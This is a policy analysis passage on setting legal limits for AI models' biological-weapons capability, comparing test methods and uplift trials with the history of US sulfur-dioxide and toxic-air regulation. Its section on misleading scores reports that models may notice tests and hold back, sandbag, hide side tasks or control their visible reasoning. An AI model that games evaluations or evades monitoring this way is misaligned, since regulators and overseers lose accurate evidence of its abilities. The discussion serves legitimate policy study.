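Setting the threshold requires a view on how much risk is acceptable, which companies have avoided stating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. The study also recommends a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If experts thought danger began at a score of 40%, a legislature might set the ceiling at 30%. The ten-point margin would be a guess about how much more ability users will find in the model after its release.

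### Three kinds of test

| Test | What it measures | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark, such as WMDP-Bio | Knowledge of facts | Experts to write the questions; very cheap to run | Whether anyone could use the answers |
| Expert troubleshooting test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test | Ability to work out what went wrong in an experiment | Specialists to write, review and attempt the questions | Manual skill, and whether a novice would know what to ask |
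| Randomised trial with novices | The difference a model makes to what people achieve | Participants' time and, for practical work, a laboratory | Any model released after the trial begins |

Multiple-choice benchmarks are more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model that scores no better than chance on a well-made test, as some filtered models did, probably lacks the knowledge being tested. A high score is harder to interpret because the same facts are used in medicine and appear in textbooks.

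The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring practical help. Its questions concern laboratory methods and failed experiments, and its makers left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of its 279 questions require the model to interpret images, and human experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. That score is low partly because test-takers must select every correct statement from a list and get no credit for a partly correct selection. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

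Models have scored above the experts' 22% since at least 2024. Anterola and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4o, from that year, at about 30% and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 52%. A legal ceiling at expert level would have prohibited GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated below its own danger threshold. Evidently a model can outperform virologists on these questions without enabling an attack, and no one can tell from the test alone where between 22% and 100% the danger begins.

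Only a trial with human participants measures uplift, the researchers' term for what a model adds to what people could do without it. The two largest recent trials, both using 2025 models, seem at first to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices worked either with several leading models and the internet or with the internet alone. They were 4.16 times as accurate with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. The sample was small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with scientific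 backgrounds did the programming tasks, typically one each.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

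The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before failing. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

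One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and a trained eye, which are hard to convey in text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right DNA fragments from a collection. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded at the task, which suggested that the practical work was the obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Much of the trouble came from bad advice, and the paper reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

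Their reanalysis can't show that the people with the wrong fragments would otherwise have succeeded. Some of its authors also work at SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and so has some stake in whether written tests predict anything. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial much less reassuring about current models. The trial required nearly 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it ended, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, three versions after the Opus 4 that participants had started with. A regulator who required this kind of evidence before each release would always be testing outdated models.

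### How certain a score has to be

Even a perfectly designed test has statistical error, because it contains only a sample of the questions that testers could have asked. Suppose the law sets a ceiling of 30% on a four-option test where blind guessing gives 25%, and a model scores 26%. The usual approximation for a one-sided 95% upper bound is

> upper bound = s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the score and n the number of questions. With 1,273 questions, the bound is 28.0%. The tester can be reasonably confident that the model's true score, the one it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, is under the ceiling. With 100 questions, the bound is 33.2%, and the same score of 26% no longer rules out a violation.

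A statute that only prohibits scores above 30% would pass the model in both cases. A more careful statute would specify who has to prove what, which matters a great deal when the test is short.

| | 100 questions | 1,273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for a model that scores 26% | 33.2% | 28.0% |
| Highest score at which a developer can show that the model is under 30% | 23% | 27.9% |
| Lowest score at which a regulator can show that the model is over 30% | 38% | 32.2% |

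If the developer must prove compliance on the short test, its model has to score 23% or less, which is worse than guessing. A model that knew nothing would pass only about 37% of the time. If the regulator must prove a violation, a model can score 37% and stay on the market. The long test narrows the range of scores where the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof from 14 points to about four, so a legislature that wants a ceiling close to chance level needs a test with well over a thousand questions.

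Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model over the limit will pass by chance. A model with a true score of 32% would get 30 or fewer questions right on a 100-question test a little more than a third of the time. A developer who could try three times with fresh questions and report only the lowest score would have about a three-in-four chance of passing, so the law would have to count every attempt.

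Trials with people have much wider margins of error. A ceiling might, for example, prohibit any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. In the laboratory trial, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a model that hinders novices and with one that exceeds the ceiling. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, and calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard formula shows that detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% nine times out of ten would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

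Anthropic has run smaller trials of its own, and decided in advance to treat a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic published no margins of error for these figures. A legal limit of 2 would have put 1.97 and 2.03 on opposite sides, although the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

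### A limit on the model or a limit on access

The specimen clause leaves open what "a model" means. It could limit the model itself, meaning what the system can do with every safeguard removed, or it could limit access, meaning what a user can get from the system once the developer has added refusals, filters that block dangerous answers, and checks on who the user is.

A limit on what a model can do and a limit on what users can access can lead to very different results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones. A limit on the model would have to allow or prohibit both, whereas a limit on access could allow Fable and treat Mythos separately, for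 instance by counting the vetting as a safeguard.

The two trials also differ in whether the models' safeguards were in place. Hong and colleagues used models with the automated safety filters switched off, so they measured something close to the model itself. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. A lenient reading of the law would therefore have helped the models of mid-2025 little, at least for questions like those in that study.

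There is a good argument for regulating access, since a locked-up ability harms nobody. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks biological AI systems by how easily people can obtain them and how serious the consequences would be, as well as by capability. Anterola and colleagues put the idea into a formula:

> harm under a given form of release = s × harm under ordinary public access

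Here s is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 when the company restricts access, and possibly more than 1 when it publishes the weights. The formula is sensible, but its values are not yet known. The team applied it to cyberattacks using values they describe as their own assumptions.

A limit on access is also harder to enforce, because safeguards can change while the weights stay the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% after release to stop it from refusing harmless questions, while still blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right decision, but a regulator who had certified the model at launch would have needed to test it again. Restricted versions need testing too, and developers give them less consistent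 attention than ordinary public releases, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026.

### Which current models a ceiling would prohibit

The leading developers already use their own biological capability thresholds, mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds still give a rough idea of what a legal ceiling would do.

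| Developer | Lower threshold | Reported status | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "CB-1": significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons | Treats its models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached it | "CB-2": significant help for expert teams in making new and far more destructive weapons. Not reached by Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |
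| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Treated GPT-5.5 as having reached it (April 2026) | "Critical": help for experts with dangerous new threats, or a model that does the whole job itself. Not reached by GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | "CBRN uplift level 1": help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it (November 2025) | None published |

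If a legislature set its ceiling at the lower threshold and applied it to the models themselves, it would prohibit Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. It would even prohibit Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model that Anthropic (2026) markets for tasks such as summarising and web browsing, because Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1 too. If the ceiling applied to access instead, developers could keep selling all three models if they could show that their safeguards work.

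At the upper threshold, neither reading would prohibit any model in the table, though that could change. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. At present, then, a limit on the model would either remove many of the best systems from the market or have no effect, depending on which threshold the legislature chose.

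The companies' classifications are also less definite than they look in a table. OpenAI treated the earlier GPT-5 as High as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic says much the same about CB-1. A law might restrict none of these models if the government had to prove that a model exceeded the limit, but it would restrict most of them if developers had to rule that out. Companies can take precautions fairly easily when the result is an extra filter. If the result were a ban, they would probably become much slower to admit that a model might have exceeded the limit.

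The wording of a threshold is another weak point. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that "many models already" met a literal reading of its upper threshold, but that this reading did not reflect the risk it had in mind. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the threshold as the point at which a model functionally replaces rare expert talent. A company can reinterpret its own policy this way, but a court applying a statute would have to start with the words, and might have prohibited models that the drafters meant to allow.

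The evidence for the upper threshold also includes a lot of expert opinion. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to carry out demanding research projects with the model's help. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making subtle errors of judgement. Mowshowitz, an independent writer who regularly reviews such documents, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but objected that Anthropic never said what result would have changed its conclusion. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR also noted that the decision relied heavily on human-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations may be the best available way to judge a model, but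 a second laboratory could not yet repeat them and expect the same answer. GovAI adds that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much between companies that their biological results are hard to compare.

### Why open weights need a stricter test

Limiting access does not justify allowing an open-weight model more hazardous capability, because users could remove safeguards like those that distinguish Fable from Mythos.

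Even testing the bare model isn't enough, because a user can train it further. In the experiments described earlier, restoring filtered knowledge cost less than $100 in computing time. A model could therefore pass the test on the day of release and fail it a week later, after a modification its developer had good reason to expect. A meaningful ceiling for open-weight models has to apply to the highest score a capable person could reach by modifying them.

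Testing whether a model can be taught hazardous knowledge requires the law to describe an attacker. The tester's budget, time limit and training text all affect the result. A filtered model might pass if the tester has $50 to spend but fail if the tester has $5,000. An unlimited budget would make the test pointless, since somebody with enough data and computing power could teach almost any model the missing subject. The regulator would have to decide which attackers the rule is meant to stop, and increase the amount of training the test allows as training becomes cheaper. Developers of open-weight models would object, correctly, that they face a stricter standard than companies whose models run on their own servers, but those companies can correct a mistake after release.

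### Four ways a score can mislead

Weak elicitation is the best documented problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with the same models, so the novices were not getting all they could from them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although the appearance of cells matters in the work they were doing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of that time performed much worse with poorly written prompts than newer ones do. It would help to train participants better and to test the model alone as well as with people. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of instruction and suspect that it was too little.

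A legal ceiling would make this problem worse by reversing the developer's incentives. Companies normally put great effort into prompts and tools to get the highest benchmark score they can, but under a ceiling they would want a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to put in little effort. A refusal can also look like inability. In one of their tests of models alone, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which is reasonable when measuring how useful a model is. Under a ceiling, the same scoring would let a dangerous model pass by declining to answer. Testers therefore need a version of the model without safety training. Developers usually have one, and Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only".

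Some models also recognise when they are being tested. After the rise from 1.82 to 1.97, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor and found that it led to more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the model may have noticed the trial and held back, but they consider chance equally possible given the small samples. If a model behaves differently during a test, its score no longer predicts how it will behave with real users.

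A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on questions it can answer correctly. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports no instances of this in monitoring of the model's use inside the company. That is somewhat reassuring, but everyday use differs from a test of weapons knowledge. The card also rates the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testers can respond by making exams look more like ordinary work and by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers. A developer could also deliberately train a model to do badly on the designated exam and normally elsewhere. A regulator's best defence against that is to include some questions the developer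 did not expect.

Leaked questions cause a different kind of error. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data for one of those tests early. Under a capability ceiling, a model that had memorised leaked answers would look more dangerous than it is, which would hurt its developer. The more serious risk for the public is that a developer who knows the questions could remove only the facts needed to answer them and leave the model's other knowledge of the subject intact.

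Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly deals with both problems but makes the test less fair. A company whose model fails a secret test will want to see the questions, and a court may well agree that it should. New questions are also never exactly as hard as the old ones. Unless the regulator includes some old questions each time and uses them to adjust the scores for difficulty, an unchanged model could exceed the legal limit one year and fall within it the next.

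## Air pollution: scrubbers, sulfur caps and toxic emissions

American air-pollution law has used both kinds of rule. Its two best-known cases favor opposite approaches, largely because of differences in what regulators could measure. For sulfur dioxide, a rule that effectively made every new coal plant install the same kind of equipment cost more than necessary, and the emissions cap that replaced it worked better for less money. For toxic chemicals such as benzene, officials spent two decades trying to set limits according to danger and covered only a handful of substances. Congress then told them to start from what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

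### A limit that plants could meet with cleaner coal

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which damages the lungs and causes acid rain. A power plant can release less of it by burning coal that contains less sulfur, or by installing a scrubber, which uses a chemical reaction to remove the gas from the exhaust.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit emissions from new plants according to the best technology already shown to work. In 1971 the EPA set the limit at 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide for every million British thermal units of heat in the coal. Officials based the limit on scrubbers, estimating that average eastern coal would release about 4 pounds and that a scrubber could remove 70% of it. That estimate was optimistic, since only three scrubbers were operating and they often broke down.

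The rule did not require plants to use scrubbers, however. New plants could burn low-sulfur coal instead, as Power Magazine's *Learning from the Clean Air Act's Tragic Flaw* recounts, and existing plants were exempt. Although the limit was originally based on a technology, it worked as a performance standard. This suited utilities that could get low-sulfur coal from the West but threatened mines in the Midwest and Appalachia, where much of the coal is high in sulfur.

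### How scrubbers became compulsory

Congress amended the Act in 1977, and in 1979 the EPA added a percentage removal requirement to the limit. According to the economist David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001), a new plant had to either remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide and emit less than 1.2 pounds, or remove 70% and emit less than 0.6 pounds. The percentage applied to whatever coal the plant burned, so a utility could not meet the requirement by switching to cleaner coal.

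Applying both rules to three kinds of coal shows which plants had to do more to comply. Emissions are in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units.

| Emissions if the plant treats nothing | Removal needed under the 1971 limit | Removal needed under the 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 70% |
| 4.0 | 70% | About 85% |
| 10.0 | 88% | 90% |

Plants burning the cleanest coal, which had needed no equipment before, now needed a scrubber, while those burning the dirtiest coal had to improve their scrubbers by two percentage points. Because every new plant had to scrub, an eastern utility had little reason to pay for western coal shipped by rail.

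That was largely the purpose. The best-known account of the politics is Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (2008, first published in 1981). In their subtitle they call the outcome a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out" for high-sulfur coal producers. They describe an alliance between groups that normally fought each other. High-sulfur producers had been lobbying for weaker limits, but they saw that compulsory scrubbers would let them keep their customers. Popp likewise reports that the aim was to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulfur coal.

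Environmental groups had their own reasons for wanting scrubbers. Regulators had been judging air quality by the concentration of gas near the ground, so utilities built very tall smokestacks that cleaned the local air by dispersing the pollution farther away. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, count more than 400 of these stacks and blame them for much of the acid rain that fell downwind. After several years of this evasion, the groups wanted equipment that removed the gas. They also hoped scrubbers would protect places in the West where the air was still clean.

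The EPA's own planning staff had proposed lowering the limit from 1.2 to 0.55 pounds and letting each utility choose its mix of cleaner coal and scrubbing. Their analysis suggested that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than requiring 90% removal everywhere and produce lower emissions nationwide, but the agency still adopted the percentage requirements.

Unfortunately, the rule also gave owners good reason to keep their old plants running, because it applied only to new plants and a scrubber could cost $100 million. Some plants that lawmakers had expected to close within a few years were still operating decades later.

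### The cap of 1990

In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and capped the industry's total emissions. The government gave power plants permits, called allowances, each covering one ton of sulfur dioxide. A plant had to buy more permits if it emitted more than its own covered, and it could sell or save any it didn't need. Owners could install a scrubber, change fuel, run the plant less or pay somebody else to make the cut. The first phase began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 the cap covered about 3,200 units and allowed 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level.

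Emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, while electricity generated from coal rose by 25%. Emissions reached the long-term target in 2007 and had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins put the saving at 15% to 90% of what a more prescriptive policy would have cost. The range is wide because nobody ran a prescriptive policy alongside the cap, so each estimate compares the cap with a different hypothetical mandate, some stricter about method than others.

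Part of the saving was also luck. Congress had deregulated the railroads in 1976 and 1980, and freight rates fell so far that low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana became affordable much further east. According to figures Popp cites, switching fuel accounted for 54.9% of the reductions in 1995 and scrubbing for 45.1%. The cap let utilities take advantage of the cheaper freight, whereas under the 1979 rule a new plant that bought the same coal would still have needed a scrubber.

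The scheme relied on instruments in the stack that measured each plant's emissions continuously all year, which the laboratory tests for cars could not do. A plant that exceeded its permits owed $2,000 for every extra ton. Permits sometimes traded at about $100, so the penalty could be twenty times the price of a permit. Compliance was close to 100%.

Congress set the cap without credible estimates of the benefits at different levels. It chose a cut that looked large enough to satisfy environmentalists but stopped short of the point where costs would rise steeply. The cap still did a great deal of good, because the sulfur dioxide it limited was causing harm. Lakes and forests recovered slowly, but later research found that the fine particles formed from sulfur dioxide were much more harmful to people than lawmakers had realised. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimated benefits of $59 billion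 to $116 billion a year, more than 95% of them from better human health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

### What engineers invented under each rule

A main argument for outcome rules is that they encourage invention. Popp tested this directly by combining American patents on sulfur dioxide control with data on 180 scrubbers at coal plants. Patenting peaked before permit trading began, although theory predicted more invention after 1990, when a plant that removed extra gas could sell the permits it saved. The earlier mandate therefore did not stop engineers from inventing.

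Regulation affected what inventors developed. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much sulfur dioxide the scrubbers removed. Patents from the 1990s lowered running costs and also increased removal. Under the 1979 rule, a utility gained nothing by exceeding its required percentage. Of the scrubbers installed under that rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Of those installed in the 1990s, 73% removed at least 95%.

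Popp estimated that each year's new patents in the 1990s raised removal efficiency by about 1.6%, after allowing for coal prices and other regulations. He also checked whether the earlier inventions were good but not yet needed by utilities. Even when he assumed that patents took 17 years to have their full effect, so that inventions from the late 1970s would peak in the mid-1990s, the older patents made almost no difference.

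The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cap. Utilities in the 1990s could choose whether to scrub, and those that did may have been the ones with the most to gain from a very good scrubber. The law also gave extra permits to some plants that installed equipment removing at least 90%. Still, the results fit the incentives well, and without the rule it is hard to explain why so many earlier scrubbers removed exactly 90%.

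Letting firms choose how to cut emissions may not be enough to produce invention either. Hounshell and his co-authors studied patents for controlling nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, and found that new technologies appeared in Japan, Germany and the United States only once strict regulations were in place. Firms seem to need a demanding rule before they invest much in cleaner technology, and the form of the rule then seems to influence whether they look for lower costs or lower emissions.

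### Toxic chemicals and the "ample margin of safety"

Toxic air pollutants are chemicals that can cause cancer or other serious illness, often in small amounts. Before 1990, the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit each one to a level that protected public health with an "ample margin of safety". This requirement specified an outcome, and it was very hard to carry out because a chemical that causes cancer may have no completely safe dose. Taken literally, it might have forced the EPA to ban all emissions and close the plants. The agency regulated only a handful of substances in two decades.

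In 1990, Congress changed the order of the EPA's work, requiring it to set limits based on technology first and only then ask whether the remaining emissions were still too dangerous. The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal about plants that sterilize medical equipment, explains how the two stages relate.

The technology stage begins by grouping similar facilities, such as all commercial sterilizers. For the larger polluters in each group, the EPA calculates a "floor" from the emission controls that a set percentage of the best-performing facilities achieve in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that a group contains 50 plants, that the law counts the best five, and that these remove 99%, 98%, 98%, 97% and 93% of a chemical. The average is

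> (99 + 98 + 98 + 97 + 93) ÷ 5 = 97%

so every plant in the group must remove at least 97%, however badly it performs today. The EPA then considers whether to demand more, taking account of cost and energy use. At no point in this calculation does anyone need to know how many cancers the chemical causes. The result is a number that plants can meet in any way they like, but the number comes from existing equipment, as the 1971 sulfur limit did.

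Within eight years of setting the limits, the EPA must carry out a residual-risk review and tighten them if the remaining emissions do not leave an ample margin of safety. At least every eight years, it must also carry out a technology review to determine whether better controls have become available. Congress had kept its old health standard but let the EPA set limits before applying it. The risk review was also a fallback. The EPA was to report on how to assess the remaining risk and recommend new legislation, and the review would go ahead only if Congress did not act on the recommendations.

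Congress wanted technology-based limits for every listed industry by 2000, an ambitious timetable that would have put the last risk reviews at around 2008.

### Ethylene oxide and the second risk review

Ethylene oxide is a gas used to sterilize medical devices that heat or moisture would ruin, and it can cause cancer. The EPA set its first limits for commercial sterilizers in December 1994, four years after Congress changed the law. More than thirty years later, officials still disagree about how dangerous the gas is. If the agency had needed to settle that question first, it might still have no limits.

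The technology stage included at least one serious mistake. The 1994 rule limited emissions from the vents that clear gas from a sterilization chamber after the door opens. In the late 1990s, several facilities that used oxidizers to control these emissions had explosions, mainly because the gas in the vents was too concentrated. The EPA could not be sure that anyone could control the vents safely, so it removed the limits in 2001 and did not set new ones until 2024.

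The EPA completed the risk review in 2006, more than three years late. It concluded that the existing limits already gave an ample margin of safety, relying on a California cancer estimate that built on the EPA's own work from 1985. Some commenters wanted the agency to allow for future changes, such as new homes near the plants. The agency replied that it did not need to, because it could revisit any rule if the evidence justified it.

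Ten years later, in 2016, EPA researchers concluded that ethylene oxide was 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as previously thought, according to Lipton and Joselow's *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (2026), a New York Times investigation. The agency had also missed its deadline for another technology review, and environmental groups sued in 2022 to force one. In 2024 the EPA issued a new rule that included a second risk review and much tighter limits. The largest facilities would have to remove 99.99% of the gas from their main chamber vents, and most would have to monitor emissions continuously.

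The Trump administration has been undoing this. In July 2025 it gave 41 facilities two more years to comply, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In March 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind all of the risk-based limits from 2024. The proposal would also let facilities replace continuous monitoring with annual tests and checks on how their equipment is running.

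Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) identifies two independent grounds for the proposal. The legal one is that the statute allows only one residual-risk review. In 2024 the EPA reasoned that it could conduct another because nothing in the law prohibited it. It now argues that Congress deliberately limited risk reviews to one, since it expressly required repeated reviews only for technology. On this reading, when the EPA said in 2006 that it could revisit any rule, it was referring to technology reviews. The EPA can still consider danger in those reviews, since it will accept a higher cost per ton for a very harmful chemical, but it could not reconsider whether the public has an ample margin of safety.

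The scientific argument is that the 2016 estimate is too uncertain to use. The EPA says that other reasonable statistical choices could have lowered the estimated danger by up to a factor of five. But even dividing 30 and 60 by five leaves the gas six to twelve times as carcinogenic as regulators had believed.

Other industries besides sterilizers are affected. SEJ's *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026) reported in August that the administration was also rewriting the 2024 rule for chemical plants. By October, Lipton and Joselow had counted 202 facilities in various industries with presidential exemptions from clean-air rules. The law permits exemptions where national security requires them and the necessary equipment is not widely available, but they found that the equipment was easy to obtain.

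This dispute shows that the law's risk stage is more fragile than its technology stage, because its science is easier to contest and Congress did not say clearly whether the EPA could repeat it. The dispute doesn't show that a two-stage law must fail, since the technology-based limits still apply to exempted sterilizers, which have to meet the standards that preceded the 2024 rule.

### The dispute among legal scholars

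Legal scholars were arguing about technology-based standards before the 1990 amendments. *Reforming Environmental Law* (Ackerman and Stewart, 1988) describes a system in which any plant that creates more than a trivial risk must install whatever technology is available, unless the cost would shut down the plant or its industry. The paper argues for market incentives instead, such as tradable permits. Ackerman also co-wrote the book on scrubbers, so the two critiques are not independent. The case for incentives is strongest where costs vary between plants. A uniform rule requires the same controls at an old, cramped plant and a new, spacious one, although the new plant might be able to make both plants' cuts for less.

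Latin (1985), by contrast, defended uniform standards in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*. He objected that reformers tend to compare existing rules, with all their faults, to an untested alternative that they assume will work perfectly. Under the toxics program before 1990, for example, the EPA produced very few limits tailored to the danger of each chemical, even though such limits sound better than ones copied from the cleanest plants.

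In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, Wagner makes the most positive case for these standards. She argues that they are quick to issue, easy to enforce, even-handed and adaptable, and that they express a moral demand that polluters do their best. She sees them as the foundation of environmental law, with permits and cost-benefit tests as later refinements. She also rejects the charge that they freeze technology. Popp's results count partly against her on this point, because there was a lot of invention under the scrubber rule but it did little for the environment.

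The two sides are partly arguing about different pollutants, and each is probably right about its own cases. Critics of technology-based standards have in mind pollutants like sulfur dioxide, which instruments can measure and which does similar harm wherever it comes from. Defenders have in mind the many substances for which officials cannot agree on a safe level. Hazardous knowledge in AI models currently looks more like those substances. No instrument measures it directly, and experts disagree about how much danger a given amount creates. A regulator who waited for them to agree might wait a very long time.

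### Lessons for a filtering mandate

The 1979 rule illustrates the problem with writing a filtering mandate as a percentage. Suppose a law required developers to remove 90% of the hazardous documents from their training data. A developer who started with 10,000 could keep 1,000. Another, whose data consisted mostly of children's stories and computer code, might start with only 100. That developer would still have to find and remove 90 of them, despite starting with a tenth as many as the first could keep. A limit on the number of hazardous documents that remain would be fairer, but it is unclear whether anyone could measure that.

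Popp's findings suggest that developers who had to run an approved filter would look for ways to run it more cheaply or to lose less useful data. Those improvements are worthwhile, but developers would have little reason to build a filter that left the model with less knowledge about weapons. Companies might also support a mandate because of its effect on competitors. Several leading developers already say they filter, so a law requiring everyone to use their method could cost them very little.

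A filtering mandate would also leave out existing models, much as the old rules exempted existing power plants, because a developer cannot filter the data of a model it has already trained. Anyone who has downloaded an unfiltered open-weight model can keep using it. If filtering made new models noticeably worse at ordinary biology, some users would have another reason to keep using the old ones.

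### Lessons for a capability ceiling

The sulfur cap is the best argument for a capability ceiling, but only some of its advantages carry over to AI models. One that does is the freedom to choose how to comply. A developer under a ceiling could benefit from a future discovery as easily as utilities benefited from cheap rail freight.

Emissions trading does not carry over to AI capability limits. Sulfur dioxide from different plants adds up, so a large cut at one can make up for a small cut at another. But an attacker needs only one capable model, so ninety-nine models below the limit do not offset one open-weight model above it. Every model would have to comply separately, which removes much of the flexibility that made the sulfur program cheap.

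A capability test is also a much weaker measurement than a stack monitor, because it samples a proxy while the monitor measures the gas itself. Capability limits are closer to the limits on ground-level pollution, which utilities met by building tall smokestacks that released the pollution where nobody was measuring it. A developer could similarly lower a model's score on the designated questions while leaving its other weapons-related knowledge intact. Congress was able to correct the mistake by measuring emissions at the top of the stack, but AI regulators do not yet have an equivalent way to measure a model's hazardous knowledge directly.

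### Filtering first, then reviewing what remains

The toxics law suggests a way to combine the two specimen clauses:

> Before pretraining, the developer shall filter hazardous biological and chemical material from the data at least as effectively as the best-performing developers. Before release, the regulator shall test the model for remaining hazardous ability, and may require further safeguards. The regulator shall repeat the test whenever new evidence suggests that an earlier test understated that ability.

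The main weakness of a plain mandate is that a weak filter satisfies it as well as a strong one. The comparison with the best developers would fix this, and regulators could enforce it without first deciding how dangerous a model with each score is.

They would still need to give every developer's models the same test. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than power plants, so one company's success could set the standard for everybody, which might discourage the company from succeeding. Popp mentions this problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. A firm that expects the regulator to tighten the rule after every improvement has less reason to improve.

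Regulators reviewing a model's remaining ability would have to decide how much is too much, so they would face all the difficulties of setting a capability limit. A two-stage law only postpones those difficulties, but developers would do some filtering in the meantime, which would give the public more protection than the toxics program did in its first twenty years.

The timing would have to be quite different for filtering, because a factory can add better equipment after eight years of operation, while a model learns from its data once. If a developer discovers after training that the filter was inadequate, it must either start again at enormous expense or rely on another safeguard, and regulators would come under heavy pressure to accept the safeguard. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to test the filter on smaller models first. However, filtering has had larger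 effects on larger models in experiments, so the small models would be an imperfect guide to how well the filter works on a large one.

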